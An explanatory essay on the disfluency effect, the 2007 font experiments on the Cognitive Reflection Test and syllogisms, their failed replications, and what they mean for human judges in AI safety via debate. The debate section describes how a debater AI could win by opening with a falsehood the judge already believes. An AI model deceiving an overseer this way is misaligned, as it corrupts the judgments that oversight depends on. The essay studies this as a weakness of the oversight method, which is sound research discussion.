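# Hard-to-Read Text and Careful Thinking: The Disfluency Effect, Its Failed Replications, and What They Mean for Judges of AI Debates

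## Intuition, reflection and the feeling of ease

The disfluency effect is the proposed tendency of people to think more carefully about a problem, and so make fewer mistakes, when the print is hard to read. The claim began with four small experiments in 2007 and attracted attention partly because changing a font costs nothing. It has held up poorly since. Meyer, Frederick and colleagues (2015), in *Disfluent Fonts Don’t Help People Solve Math Problems*, pooled 17 experiments with more than 7,000 participants and found no gain on the test that had made the claim famous.

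For the effect to be real, the print has to feel difficult, the reader has to respond to that feeling by thinking longer, and the longer thought has to change more answers from wrong to right than from right to wrong. Much of the confusion about disfluency comes from treating evidence for one of these steps as evidence for the next.

### The Cognitive Reflection Test

*Cognitive Reflection and Decision Making* (Frederick, 2005) introduced the Cognitive Reflection Test (CRT), a well-known measure of how well people resist the first response that occurs to them. The test has three short arithmetic problems, each with a lure, a tempting wrong answer that a quick check would expose.

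| Problem | Lure | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| A bat and a ball together cost $1.10, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. What is the price of the ball? | 10 cents | 5 cents |
| Five machines need 5 minutes to make 5 widgets. How many minutes do 100 machines need for 100 widgets? | 100 minutes | 5 minutes |
| A patch of lily pads doubles in size daily and takes 48 days to fill a lake. How many days does it take to fill half the lake? | 24 days | 47 days |

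In the bat-and-ball problem, if the ball costs *x* dollars, the bat costs *x* + 1.00, and together they cost 2*x* + 1.00. Setting that equal to 1.10 gives 2*x* = 0.10, so *x* = 0.05. The ball costs 5 cents and the bat $1.05.

Almost everyone thinks of 10 cents first. Frederick and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's explanation, quoted in the blog post *The Bat and Ball Problem Revisited*, is that $1.10 splits naturally into $1 and 10 cents, and 10 cents is about the right size for the answer. One subtraction exposes the error, because a $1.00 bat costs only 90 cents more than a 10-cent ball. The other two problems are just as quick to solve on a second look. Each machine makes one widget in 5 minutes however many machines there are, and a patch that doubles every day covers half the lake the day before it covers all of it.

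People nevertheless do poorly. Frederick gave the test to 3,428 people, most of them American undergraduates, and they averaged 1.24 correct answers out of 3. A third solved none. Even at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, the best-scoring location, fewer than half solved all three.

Frederick had several reasons for thinking that the lure comes first even to people who end up with the right answer. In the margins of the answer sheets he often found a 10 crossed out next to a 5, and never the reverse. People also did much better on a problem with the same structure and no convenient split, in which a banana and a bagel come to 37 cents together and the banana is 13 cents dearer. (The bagel costs 12 cents.)

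Frederick's most suggestive finding is that people who got the bat-and-ball problem wrong found it easier than people who got it right. Those who answered 10 cents guessed that 92 percent of others would solve it, while those who correctly answered 5 cents guessed 62 percent. This doesn't show that making the problem feel harder would help people solve it, because solving it could just as well be what makes it feel harder. Frederick thinks the successful people had mentally crossed out 10 cents and so knew there was a trap. If he is right, the sense of difficulty comes partly from checking, and making the problem feel harder in some other way need not lead people to check.

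### Fast and slow thinking

Psychologists usually explain errors like these with a dual-process theory, which distinguishes fast, effortless intuition ("System 1") from slow, effortful reasoning ("System 2"). Frederick illustrates System 1 with recognising your mathematics teacher's face as she walks into the room, and System 2 with working out the square root of 19,163, for which no number springs to mind. The CRT problems are tricky because they trigger System 1 but require System 2. In this literature, "analytic thinking" means slow, deliberate reasoning that can check a first intuition and replace it.

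On the traditional account, thinking hard is demanding, so people try to avoid it. Most stay with whatever comes to mind first, and only those with enough ability and motivation complete the slower reasoning. De Neys (2023) reviews the evidence for this account in *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking*. People who give the supposedly deliberate answer do tend to take longer and score higher on tests of cognitive ability. In many experiments, that answer became less common when people were under time pressure or had to do a memory task at the same time, but later studies and large replications often found weak effects or none.

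De Neys goes further, concluding that there is no solid ground for assuming that intuition cannot produce the correct answer. Some people may see immediately that the ball costs 5 cents. If so, a quick answer does not prove carelessness, and an experimenter cannot judge the quality of someone's reasoning by how long they took to answer.

The theory also leaves open what makes a person stop and check, which is the question that matters here. De Neys calls this the switch problem, and he thinks the leading solutions fail because they assume that only slow reasoning can produce the right answer. If that were true, someone solving the bat-and-ball problem would have nothing in mind that conflicts with 10 cents until they began to reason slowly, and so would have no reason to begin. Theorists who hold that intuition and deliberation differ only in degree face the same question, since they must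 explain why a person puts more effort into one problem than another.

### Monitoring one's own thinking

One proposed answer is that people rely on their sense of how their thinking is going. Metacognition is a person's monitoring of their own thinking, such as sensing how hard a problem is. Ackerman and Thompson (2017), in *Meta-Reasoning*, compare it to a thermostat, which tracks the temperature in the background and can start or stop the furnace. Feeling uncertain can likewise start further thought, and feeling certain can end it.

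For problems like those in the CRT, the important signal is the feeling of rightness, which is how right a first answer feels when a person gives it. Researchers study it by asking participants to answer each problem twice. Participants first give the answer that comes to mind, often against a deadline or while doing a second task, and rate how right it feels. They then reconsider and answer again. Participants seldom change a first answer that felt strongly right. They spend longer reconsidering one that felt doubtful and change it more often.

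This arrangement is sensible, but the feeling depends on how quickly an answer comes to mind. Ackerman and Thompson report that quick answers feel right whether or not they are correct, and 10 cents comes to mind very quickly. People do have some awareness of their mistakes. On the CRT, participants reported a stronger sense of error after wrong answers than after right ones. They had no chance to revise, though, so it remains unclear whether that sense would have led them to reconsider.

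This cue is called processing fluency, which is how easy it feels to take in or think about something. Disfluency is the feeling of difficulty. One source of ease is perceptual fluency, or how easily someone can read a text, which depends on its font, contrast or size. Another is answer fluency, or how easily and quickly a first answer comes to mind.

Hard-to-read print lowers perceptual fluency, whereas the lure is tempting because of answer fluency. The usual proposal is that one affects the other because people confuse them. Schwarz et al. (2021), reviewing several decades of experiments, argue that ease and difficulty feel much the same whatever their source, and that people are more sensitive to these feelings than to where they come from. A reader often cannot tell whether a text is hard to follow because they are tired, the light is poor or the argument makes no sense. Someone squinting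 at a faint font might therefore conclude that the problem itself is hard and slow down.

The same review gives reasons to doubt that this will happen reliably. Once people realise that the font is causing their difficulty, the feeling stops influencing their judgment, and a bad font is easy to notice. What people infer from difficulty also varies with the task. They take ease as a sign of familiarity when asked whether they have seen something before, and as a sign of longer exposure when asked how long it was on the screen. Changes in fluency also have more influence than a steady level of it, so someone who reads a whole test in one hard-to-read font may react less than someone who alternates between hard-to-read and clear items. A simpler worry is that once the reader has deciphered the words, the answer "10 cents" may come to mind as quickly as it would in a clear font.

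### Time, confidence, changed answers and accuracy

Researchers have measured the effects of disfluency in at least four ways, and reports of "deeper thinking" often run them together.

Time spent on a problem is the easiest measure to record but the hardest to interpret. Readers may spend extra seconds on a badly printed problem making out the letters, wondering about the choice of font, or, as Meyer and colleagues suggest, finding reasons for their first answer instead of testing it.

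People generally grow more confident as they work on a problem, but Ackerman and Thompson describe evidence that they also lower their standards over time. After long thought, they can end up guessing, with confidence as low as 20 percent, even when they could have said "I don't know". A person may also feel highly confident only because the answer came quickly.

Experimenters can detect a change of answer only if they record both the first and last responses, and many record only the last. Changing an answer doesn't always improve it. A person can move from 10 cents to the correct 5, from 5 to 10, or from 10 to another wrong answer.

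The famous claim was about accuracy. Frederick thought that catching the error in the bat-and-ball problem amounted to solving it. That seems too optimistic for the test as a whole. In two of their experiments, Meyer and colleagues told people that the three lures were wrong and let them revise their answers. Only 2,145 of the 5,325 participants (about 40%) then had all three problems right.

Suppose that 20 people take the CRT in clear print and average 1.4 correct answers, while another 20 take it in poor print and average 2.0. Whether that difference of 0.6 is large depends on how much scores vary from person to person. The standard deviation measures this spread, and it was about 1.2 in the data that Meyer and colleagues pooled. Cohen's *d* is the difference between the two averages divided by the standard deviation. Here it is 0.6 / 1.2 = 0.5, which means the poor-print group scored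 half a standard deviation higher.

With so few people, much of that difference could be due to luck. Researchers show this uncertainty with a 95 percent confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that would capture the true difference about 95 percent of the time if the study were repeated many times. In this invented example, the interval runs from about −0.2 to 1.4 correct answers, so the data are consistent with anything from a small harm to a large benefit. With 2,000 people in each group and the same averages, it would shrink to between 0.53 and 0.67. A small experiment can therefore produce a large *d* by chance, while a narrow interval around zero from a large experiment is good evidence that any effect is tiny.

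### Debate between AI systems

Interest in careful readers now extends to the supervision of artificial intelligence. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed a method for questions that a human cannot answer or check unaided. Two AI systems each answer a question, then take turns making short statements. A judge, who knows less than either system, reads the exchange and decides which one gave the most true and useful information. Each system aims only to win. The judge could not verify, say, a proof thousands of pages long in unfamiliar mathematics, but the debaters can narrow their dispute to a single step that the judge can check. The method depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie, which Irving and colleagues treat as an empirical question. They write that it could fail if one debater opens with a falsehood that the judge already believes, because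 the other may need premises that both systems accept and the judge does not. People tend to rate an argument by whether they believe its conclusion, a habit known as belief bias, so a true but counterintuitive answer may lose to a plausible false one.

A judge in that position is like someone considering the answer "10 cents". The wrong answer feels right, and whether the judge rejects it depends on stopping to follow the rebuttal. Irving and colleagues' first experiment could not show how people would behave here, because the judge was an image classifier that saw six pixels of a handwritten digit. Debate raised its accuracy from 59.4 to 88.9 percent. For human judges, they suggest taking a majority vote of several people, giving more weight to those who judge well, trying different instructions, or training. Most of these take money or time, and overseers of AI systems may need a great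 many judgments. It would therefore be useful if judges became more careful when the transcript was roughened, meaning made harder to read without changing its words, because roughening costs almost nothing.

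## The 2007 experiments and the proposed mechanism

The claim that hard-to-read print makes people more careful goes back to *Overcoming Intuition*, a 2007 paper by the psychologists Alter, Oppenheimer, Epley and Eyre. They proposed that a feeling of difficulty acts as an alarm that makes a person stop relying on intuition and start to reason.

Frederick found that people who solved the bat-and-ball problem thought it was harder than those who got it wrong did. According to Meyer and colleagues, this suggested that cues of difficulty might improve scores. Alter and colleagues set out to provide such a cue themselves.

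### How the print is supposed to change the answer

Applied to the CRT, their proposal has five steps:

1. The experimenter prints the problems in a faint or cramped font without changing a word.
2. Reading takes more effort, and the reader feels it.
3. The reader mistakes the difficulty of reading for difficulty in the problem.
4. The reader therefore puts less trust in the first answer, such as 10 cents.
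5. The reader works through the problem deliberately and, if able to, finds the mistake.

Psychologists call the third step misattribution, and the theory depends on it. *Can Intrinsic and Extrinsic Metacognitive Cues Shield Against Distraction in Problem Solving?* points out that a font changes only the surface of the text, so it can change how hard a problem seems without changing how hard it is.

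Schwarz et al. distinguish between using a feeling of difficulty as evidence for a judgment and letting it influence how one approaches the task. Alter and colleagues had the second in mind. The feeling contains no information about the price of the ball, but they proposed that a reader who feels some strain switches to a better method and so reaches a better answer.

According to Newman (2018), people can also mistake difficulty caused by fonts, colour contrast or noise for a sign that a message makes no sense, is false or comes from an untrustworthy source. Someone who reacted this way to a CRT printed in faint type would distrust the question, but the theory requires them to distrust their own answer.

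Faint print could also raise scores without misattribution. People often skim a word problem for its numbers, and a bad font may force them to read every word. Or they may suspect a trick and check everything twice. Researchers could help tell these explanations apart by warning half the participants that the font is poor. The warning should remove the benefit if misattribution is the cause, but leave the benefit unchanged if it comes from reading every word.

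### The four experiments

For the first experiment, the researchers recruited 40 Princeton undergraduates at the student campus centre and gave them the CRT on paper. Half of them, chosen at random, read it in black 12-point Myriad Web. The other half read it in 10-point italics of the same typeface, printed in 10 percent grey. The students sat alone or in small groups, and the experimenter made sure each worked independently.

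Students with the clear version averaged 1.90 correct answers out of 3, and students with the faint version averaged 2.45. The difference is a Cohen's *d* of 0.71, which is large for a change of font. The *p*-value was 0.03, below the conventional 0.05 threshold for statistical significance, meaning that if the font made no difference, a gap at least this big would turn up about 3 percent of the time. The reported figures imply a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 0.05 to 1.05 extra correct answers, so even taken at face value, the result is compatible with either a trivial benefit or a very large one.

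The fourth experiment used the same two fonts with 41 Princeton students, who judged syllogisms. A syllogism has two premises and a conclusion, and the students had to say whether the conclusion followed. Suppose that all the bakers are runners and some of the runners are swimmers. It doesn't follow that some of the bakers are swimmers, even though it sounds right. The runners who swim could all be people who don't bake. Students who read the faint print answered 64 percent of the problems correctly, compared with 43 percent for those who read the clear print.

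The researchers also considered whether a hard-to-read font might work by worsening people's mood, since mood can affect how carefully people think. They asked the students in the fourth experiment to rate their happiness from 1 to 7. The averages were 4.50 with clear print and 4.29 with faint print, too close to count as a difference, and the advantage of the faint print remained after adjusting for mood. This makes mood an unlikely explanation, but it does not establish misattribution in particular.

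The other two experiments did not use puzzles in faint type. Experiment 2 tested persuasion, using lettering that was hard to read. Participants who saw this lettering relied less on peripheral cues, which are features of a message that have no bearing on the strength of its argument, such as how competent a speaker looks. This experiment is the one most like judging a debate, because a judge also has to ignore a debater's manner and attend to the argument. But relying less on peripheral cues does not show that participants attended more to the argument. A reader could discount the speaker's appearance because they were following the argument more closely, or because the whole message had become less convincing.

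In the third experiment, participants who furrowed their brows while making judgments relied less on heuristics, or mental shortcuts. Thompson, Ackerman, Sidi and colleagues (2013), in *The role of answer fluency and perceptual fluency*, restate the hypothesis to say that hard-to-read print or a furrowed brow creates "metacognitive unease", which shifts people away from intuition and towards analysis. People tend to frown when they concentrate, so frowning might make an ordinary task feel demanding. Frowning does not make the text harder to read, so slower reading cannot explain the result.

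The agreement across four different tasks and three sources of difficulty was a good part of the paper's appeal, but it is less reassuring than it looks. Andrew Meyer, the lead author of the pooled study, later described all four experiments as having small samples, subtle manipulations and noisy measures. Experiments like that usually miss an effect even when there is one. If the effect was real and each experiment had an even chance of detecting it, which is a generous assumption, all four would succeed only one time in 16.

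The experiments also provide little evidence for the middle steps of the proposed mechanism. Researchers can easily confirm that a font is hard to read by asking people to rate it, but a rating covers only the first two of the five steps. For the CRT, the researchers compared final scores but did not time the students, so the result cannot show whether those with the faint version thought for longer, let alone whether they thought of 10 cents first and then rejected it. In 2013, Alter, Oppenheimer and Epley defended the theory by arguing that disfluency prompts analytic thinking without always improving accuracy.

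### One problem out of three

Meyer and colleagues went back to the first experiment and broke the scores down by problem. With 20 students in each group, their percentages convert into these numbers of correct answers:

| Problem | Clear print | Faint print |
|---|---|---|
| Bat and ball | 16 of 20 | 15 of 20 |
| Widgets | 4 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| Lily pads | 18 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| All three | 38 of 60 | 49 of 60 |

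The whole gain came from the widgets problem. Scores on the lily-pad problem were identical, and one fewer student solved the bat-and-ball problem in faint print than in clear print. But people who describe the study tend to use the bat-and-ball problem as their example, and Meyer and colleagues complain that some writers have claimed outright that disfluent fonts help with it.

A defender of the theory could reasonably reply that faint print had little room to show a benefit on the bat-and-ball and lily pads problems. Of the 22 mistakes made by students with clear print, only four were on the bat-and-ball problem and two on the lily pads, while 16 were on the widgets problem. The experiment therefore provides no evidence that faint print helps with the bat-and-ball or lily pads problems, but it doesn't rule out a benefit.

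Meyer and colleagues attribute the result to a control group that scored unusually low by chance. Only 20 percent of the students given clear print solved the widgets problem, a lower rate than in any other population they examined except students at Georgia Southern University. Half of a separate sample of 300 Princeton students solved it. If the control group had matched that rate, the experiment's *p*-value would have been 0.36, and by their account there would have been no result to replicate.

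This explanation is plausible but incomplete, because the students with faint print were just as unusual. If half of all Princeton students can solve the problem, we would expect 10 out of 20 in each group, and 16 is as far above that as 4 is below it. Twenty of the 40 students solved the problem, and if the font had no effect, random assignment would divide those 20 between the groups this unevenly only about once in 2,800 experiments. Luck does not easily explain a gap that large, even considering that critics singled it out after looking at many results.

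The gap did not recur. Across the 17 experiments that Meyer and colleagues pooled, including this one, 45 percent of people solved the widgets problem in normal print and 46 percent in disfluent print. The theory does not obviously explain why a font would help people solve one tempting problem at Princeton but none of these problems elsewhere.

### Two syllogisms out of six

The syllogism experiment raises a different difficulty. Each student answered six problems, but the 64 and 43 percent come from only two of them.

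Alter and colleagues had chosen the six using success rates from earlier research. Two were easy (about 85 percent of people got them right), two were moderately difficult (50 percent), and two were very difficult (20 percent). The researchers left the easy and very difficult pairs out of the analysis because they thought careful thinking could make no visible difference to either. People could get the easy ones right without much thought, and even systematic reasoning would not guarantee a correct answer on the hardest ones.

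The exclusion makes some sense, because a problem that everyone or nobody solves tells us little about the benefits of effort. But Meyer and colleagues point out that the four omitted syllogisms did not show the predicted effect, and an exclusion that removes results unfavorable to the hypothesis needs a better justification than other exclusions.

The statistician Andrew Gelman objected that the researchers had made this choice after seeing the data, and had discarded two-thirds of the data because it did not fit their story. He argued that they could have explained a benefit on the easy or the difficult syllogisms just as well. The mood ratings gave them similar freedom, because if the font had mattered only after adjusting for mood, they could have presented that as the finding.

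It is unclear from the researchers' published reasoning when they decided to exclude most of the syllogisms. They had sorted the syllogisms by difficulty in advance, using other people's data, so they did not invent the categories to suit the results. But they could have done this without planning to exclude most of the problems, and it would be odd to give participants four problems that the researchers already expected to be uninformative.

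Their rule is also hard to apply consistently. In the CRT experiment, they kept the lily-pad problem even though 90 percent of the students with clear print solved it. Only 20 percent of those students solved the widgets problem, which made it as hard as the syllogisms that the researchers threw out for being too hard. But the usual rate at Princeton is 50 percent, which would make it the kind of moderately difficult problem on which they expected the font to help. With a rule this flexible, researchers can find support for a theory without doing anything they would recognise as cheating.

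Gelman's broader complaint was that the experiment was too small, and he compared it to weighing a feather on a bathroom scale. In the CRT study, with 40 students and scores as variable as theirs were, a difference smaller than about half a problem could not have reached statistical significance. If the true benefit had been a tenth of a problem, the experiment could have reported a significant benefit only by exaggerating it about fivefold. A small study can produce a significant effect only if that effect is large, so the large size isn't a sign that at least some of the effect is real.

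Only two syllogisms counted, so each student could score 0, 1 or 2, and the two groups' average scores differed by 0.42 of a problem. The paper reports this difference as significant at the 0.05 level, but on the usual two-sided test, the published test statistic (*t* = 2.01 with 39 degrees of freedom) gives a *p*-value of about 0.051, just above that level. The difference between 0.049 and 0.051 is unimportant, but a result this close to the threshold would probably not have held under many other choices about which problems to count.

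Another problem is that Alter and colleagues measured only the proportion of correct answers, as Trippas, Handley and Verde (2014) note in *Fluency and belief bias in deductive reasoning*. That proportion depends on both how well people can tell valid arguments from invalid ones and how willing they are to call any argument valid. Suppose faint print puts people in a worse mood and makes them more likely to say that a conclusion doesn't follow. They will do better on invalid syllogisms and worse on valid ones, without reasoning any better about either. If most of the scored problems are invalid, their overall score will rise anyway. The same problem would arise with a debate judge who became more suspicious of both sides.

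Gelman mistakenly presented the syllogism study as the experiment that Meyer and colleagues had tried to replicate, and Meyer wrote to correct him. The pooled study concerned the CRT, the first of the four experiments, and nobody had dropped any problems from that one. Meyer said its weakness was subtler and referred Gelman to the widgets problem. Gelman's criticism still applies to the syllogism study, but not to the more famous CRT result. A large test of the syllogism finding has since produced a *d* of −0.03, compared with 0.64 in the original, according to FORRT's *Overcoming intuition*, an entry in a catalogue of replications.

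### From the campus centre to transcription software

Most people who know about the CRT experiment learned of it through Daniel Kahneman's *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011). Kahneman reported that 90 percent of the students who saw the normal font made at least one mistake, compared with 35 percent of those who saw the barely legible one. He drew the sweeping conclusion that cognitive strain mobilises System 2, whatever its source.

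Kahneman's percentages are correct, but they make the effect look more general than it was. They are the shares of students who made at least one mistake; 2 students had perfect scores with clear print and 13 with hard-to-read print. Since 16 of the 20 students with clear print missed the widgets problem, at least 80 percent of that group would have been counted as making a mistake even if they had answered everything else correctly. A reader who learns only that errors fell from 90 to 35 percent will naturally assume that students improved across the test.

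The journalist Malcolm Gladwell went further in *David and Goliath* (2013), telling readers that the easiest way to raise people's scores on the CRT was to make it slightly harder. Alter included the experiment in his own popular book, *Drunk Tank Pink*, the same year. He also discussed his fluency research for a general audience in a conversation published by Edge, where one example was that stocks with pronounceable ticker codes tend to do better when they first begin trading.

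Terence Burnham of Chapman University read about the study in Kahneman's book about an hour before teaching a class on a related topic. He made two versions of the CRT, gave them to his 20 students, and found no significant benefit from the hard-to-read one. The class was too small to settle the question, but he wrote to Frederick, who was already looking into it, and about three years later both co-authored the pooled study.

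The failed replications did little to slow citations of the original paper. In *The study that just won't die* (2025), the behavioural scientist Jason Collins compares citation counts, following Burnham's April 2015 suggestion for measuring how quickly a field learns. The original paper had 344 citations when Burnham made the suggestion and 1,442 by November 2025, while the two main papers reporting failed replications had 349 and 139 by then.

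Citation counts are a crude measure, because some of the people citing the 2007 paper will have been criticising it. The paper also had a head start of several years, but that cannot explain the whole gap. Since April 2015 it has gained 1,098 citations. The two replication papers can have gained at most 450 between them, because one already had 38 by then.

Collins wrote his post in response to a 2025 *Harvard Business Review* article about introducing AI tools at work. The article recommends adding some friction to a hypothetical AI transcription tool, for example by displaying the words in a harder-to-read font. According to the article, this "actually helps people scrutinize the text more closely", so they find and correct more errors.

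Collins followed the article's link to a 2009 review in which Alter and Oppenheimer never state that disfluent fonts improve accuracy or help people correct errors. He traced the claim to the 2007 paper, which the review cites. By then the replications had been in print for at least ten years.

Even if the original result had held up, it would only weakly support this advice, because none of the four 2007 experiments tested proofreading. The Princeton students had an accurate text and needed to catch a mistake in their own reasoning, whereas someone checking a transcript needs to catch a mistake in the text, such as "fifteen" where the speaker said "fifty". Faint grey italics make those words harder to tell apart.

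## Whether hard-to-read print produces more correct answers

To check the Princeton result with many more people, Meyer and colleagues combined data from the original 40 students with three experiments that Thompson and colleagues had published in 2013 and 13 new ones of their own. Each experiment compared how many CRT questions people answered correctly in clear and in hard-to-read print. Meyer and colleagues also asked on a mailing list for specialists in judgment whether anyone else had tried this, because researchers often leave failed experiments unpublished. Some people replied with looser variations on the idea, but nobody reported another direct replication.

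### Seventeen experiments on the CRT

The 7,367 participants included students at Yale, Michigan, Chapman, Georgia Southern, Saskatchewan and the Technion in Israel, residents of New Haven, Canadians who answered notices on local websites, and workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid online tasks. The 3,657 people who read clear print averaged 1.43 correct answers out of 3, and the 3,710 who read hard-to-read print averaged 1.42. Meyer and colleagues calculated a 95 percent interval for the difference, from 0.06 fewer correct answers with hard-to-read print to 0.05 more.

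| Sample | People | Clear print | Hard-to-read print |
|---|---|---|---|
| Princeton, 2007 | 40 | 1.90 | 2.45 |
| Mechanical Turk | 5,191 | 1.37 | 1.37 |
| The other 15 samples combined | 2,136 | 1.57 | 1.52 |
| All 17 samples | 7,367 | 1.43 | 1.42 |

The Mechanical Turk sample supplies about 70 percent of the people, so anything unusual about those workers would affect the pooled average. Of these workers, 57 percent had seen at least one of the problems before, and someone who remembers that the ball costs 5 cents doesn't need to work it out. But the workers who were new to the problems averaged 0.99 correct answers in clear print and 1.00 in hard-to-read print, so familiarity doesn't explain the lack of a benefit. The overall result doesn't depend on the Mechanical Turk workers either. The published averages for the other 15 samples imply an interval of roughly 0.15 fewer correct answers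 to 0.05 more, with the same upper end as before.

Meyer and colleagues also ran an analysis that counts each experiment once, giving the 5,191 Mechanical Turk workers no more weight than 71 residents of New Haven. The method, named after the sociologist Samuel Stouffer, converts each experiment's result into a *z*-score, which is roughly the number of standard errors between that result and zero. It then adds the scores and divides the sum by the square root of the number of experiments. The combined *z* was 0.72, with a *p*-value of 0.47, so there was still no sign of an effect. The results leaned slightly against hard-to-read print, with lower scores in ten experiments, higher scores in six and no difference in one. Only the Princeton experiment found a statistically significant benefit.

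An average of zero could still result from a real benefit in some groups and a real harm in others, but the results of the 17 experiments would then be more scattered than chance alone would make them. Cochran's *Q* measures this scatter. When every sample shares the same true effect, *Q* should be close to the number of experiments minus one, which here is 16. With the Princeton experiment included, it was 16.1. The Princeton result is also less strange when considered as one of 17. If a font does nothing and researchers test it 17 times, there is about a 23 percent chance that at least one test will favour the font as strongly as that one did.

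This kind of test can easily miss a difference confined to one or two small samples, so Meyer and colleagues also looked at the groups most likely to show a benefit. People who took the CRT on paper averaged 1.73 with clear print and 1.75 with hard-to-read print, and people who took it on a computer averaged 1.35 and 1.34. The most promising group was people whom experimenters had approached in public places, as at Princeton. They averaged 1.91 with clear print and 2.00 with hard-to-read print, but the difference was not significant (*p* = 0.23). Partway through the research, the *p*-value for this group had been 0.11, so the team ran one more experiment in public places at Yale, where the students with hard-to-read print did slightly worse.

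Meyer and colleagues suggest that a hard-to-read font might raise scores in public experiments by changing who takes part. A person who accepts a questionnaire from a stranger can glance at it and hand it back. If faint print leads the least motivated people to do this, those who remain will score higher on average, even though the font has not improved anyone's thinking. The same thing could happen wherever people are free to stop reading.

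The replications don't seem to have failed because their print was too easy to read. For the 2007 experiment, a separate group of 13 people rated the faint font 3.08 on a five-point scale of reading difficulty and the clear one 1.54. The Mechanical Turk workers rated their hard-to-read font, a small grey italic, at 3.7 and their clear font at 1.8, so the replication font was if anything harder to read. Seven of the new experiments used the same black and grey Myriad Web as the original. The 999 participants in those seven experiments averaged 1.73 correct answers with the black font and 1.71 with the grey.

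### What small and large samples can detect

With 40 people, only a large difference could have reached significance, and a short calculation gives the exact threshold. With *n* people in each of two groups, the test statistic is

*t* = *d* × √(*n*/2).

With 20 people per group, √(20/2) is 3.16. The result is significant at the usual level only if *t* is above 2.02, so *d* has to be above 2.02 / 3.16 = 0.64. A study that finds a smaller effect counts as a failure and is likely to go unpublished.

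If hard-to-read print helped slightly, with a true *d* of 0.1, an experiment with 20 people per group would find a significant difference about 6 percent of the time, compared with 5 percent for a font that had no effect. When the experiment did find a significant difference for the helpful font, the font would appear harmful about one time in five. Researchers would need about 1,570 people per group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the effect.

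The pooled data are large enough. CRT scores had a standard deviation of about 1.2, so the standard error of the difference between the two fonts is

1.2 × √(1/3,657 + 1/3,710) ≈ 0.028 correct answers.

A 95 percent interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 0.055, either way, which agrees with the interval that Meyer and colleagues obtained by repeatedly resampling their data. Its upper end is 0.05 of a correct answer. Dividing that by the standard deviation of 1.2 gives a *d* of about 0.04, so the data rule out any larger average benefit at this level of confidence.

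For a group of 20 people answering 60 problems between them, the Princeton result amounts to 11 more correct answers with faint print than with clear print. The most favourable value in the pooled interval amounts to one more correct answer. An effect that small could still exist, but nobody would notice it in a classroom or an office, and it would be a poor reason to choose a font.

### The syllogism experiment

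The 2007 paper used syllogisms as well as the CRT. *Many Labs 2* (Klein, Vianello and colleagues, 2018) repeated the syllogism experiment as part of an attempt to replicate 28 published findings with 15,305 people in 36 countries and territories. Each participant completed about half of the studies in a web browser, in random order, which took about half an hour. Other researchers reviewed the procedures before data collection began, and the team registered its plans publicly.

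The replication used the same two fonts as the original study. Klein and colleagues also turned the original choice of moderately difficult syllogisms into a rule, which prevented anyone from selecting problems because they gave favorable results. They dropped any syllogism that fewer than 25 percent or more than 75 percent of people in a sample had solved, counting both fonts together, and scored the rest.

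The main comparison covered only people who took the test in English and in a laboratory, as the original researchers had advised. People at home can enlarge the text until it is easy to read, and some translations might have needed a different typeface. These 2,580 people solved an average of 1.13 syllogisms with the clear font and 1.10 with the hard-to-read font. The *d* was −0.03, a tiny difference in the opposite direction from the original study, where *d* was 0.64. Across all 6,935 people who did the task, the averages were 1.06 and 1.03, and *d* was again −0.03.

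Klein and colleagues give the same 95 percent interval for both comparisons, −0.08 to 0.01. This interval can be right only for the full sample, because the smaller group of 2,580 must have a wider one. The test statistic they report for that group implies about −0.11 to 0.05. The error makes no practical difference, since neither interval comes near the original estimate of 0.64. That estimate was itself imprecise, with an interval from just below zero to 1.25.

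They also scored the two syllogisms that Alter and colleagues had used. In the full sample, people with the hard-to-read font solved an average of 0.75 of the two, and people with the clear font solved 0.79. With so many participants, even this difference was significant (*p* = 0.039), so the hard-to-read font slightly lowered scores on the original measure. The difference is too small to worry about, and it was one of several comparisons, but it makes a benefit very unlikely.

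The project reproduced 15 of its 28 findings with the same methods and many of the same participants, and it made little difference overall whether people took part in a laboratory or online. These results weaken one possible explanation for the failed replication, that people who click through half an hour of unrelated tasks pay too little attention for any subtle influence to show. Collins notes that before the results were known, other researchers surveyed about the hard-to-read print finding gave it a 42 percent chance of replicating, and those trading in a prediction market gave it 32 percent.

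### People who are bad with numbers, and problems without any

One explanation for the failures is that thinking harder does not help a person who can't do the math. Someone might read the bat-and-ball problem in faint print, feel uneasy about answering 10 cents, try to work out the answer and get stuck. The faint print would have made them think more carefully without improving their score.

Sirota, Theodoropoulou and Juanchich (2021), in *Disfluent fonts do not help people to solve math and non-math problems*, tested this explanation in two ways. They measured participants' numeracy, or skill with numbers, and they added a verbal version of the CRT, whose problems have tempting wrong answers but need no mathematics. In a riddle of this type, Mary's father has five daughters, four of them are called Nana, Nene, Nini and Nono, and the reader must name the fifth. Many people will think of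 Nunu, but rereading the riddle is enough to see that she is Mary.

In the first experiment, with 310 people, the hard-to-read font did not help with the verbal problems or, whatever the participants' numeracy, with the numerical ones. In the second experiment, with 311 people, participants whom the researchers told to pay attention and reflect solved substantially more of the verbal problems. More careful thought could therefore improve answers to these problems, so the font's failure to help can't be explained by extra thought being useless on them, as it might be if people either see the trick or don't.

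An experiment with 310 people could still miss an effect as small as *d* = 0.1. To get a more precise estimate, Sirota and colleagues combined their numerical results with those of the 17 earlier experiments. The combined effect was −0.01, with a 95 percent interval of −0.05 to 0.03, measured in Hedges' *g*, which is Cohen's *d* with a small correction for sample size. They also calculated a Bayes factor, which compares how well two hypotheses predict the data. The results were about 152 times more likely if the font had no effect than if it had the kind of benefit their alternative hypothesis assumed.

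### Results in favour of hard-to-read print

After the pooled study came out, Andrew Meyer learned of another experiment that supported the original claim. Students in a Dartmouth classroom did significantly better on the CRT when it was in a hard-to-read font. Meyer described the experiment as moderately substantial. He added it and Burnham's class of 20 to the earlier total and counted 19 attempts, two of which, at Princeton and Dartmouth, found a significant benefit.

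The Dartmouth result should be counted, but it would barely change the average unless the class was very large. Even if 200 students took part and the hard-to-read font raised their scores by half a problem, nearly as much as at Princeton, adding them to the pooled data would move the overall difference only from about −0.01 correct answers to about zero.

Rotello and Heit reported a successful replication with syllogisms in 2009, in a paper mainly about how the length and validity of arguments affect reasoning. Meyer and colleagues list four failed replications, one of them unpublished. The most informative may be the experiment in *Fluency and belief bias in deductive reasoning*, in which 76 students at Plymouth University each judged 64 syllogisms. Half of the syllogisms were valid, and half of the valid ones and half of the invalid ones had believable conclusions. This balance let the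 researchers separate good reasoning from a general reluctance to accept arguments.

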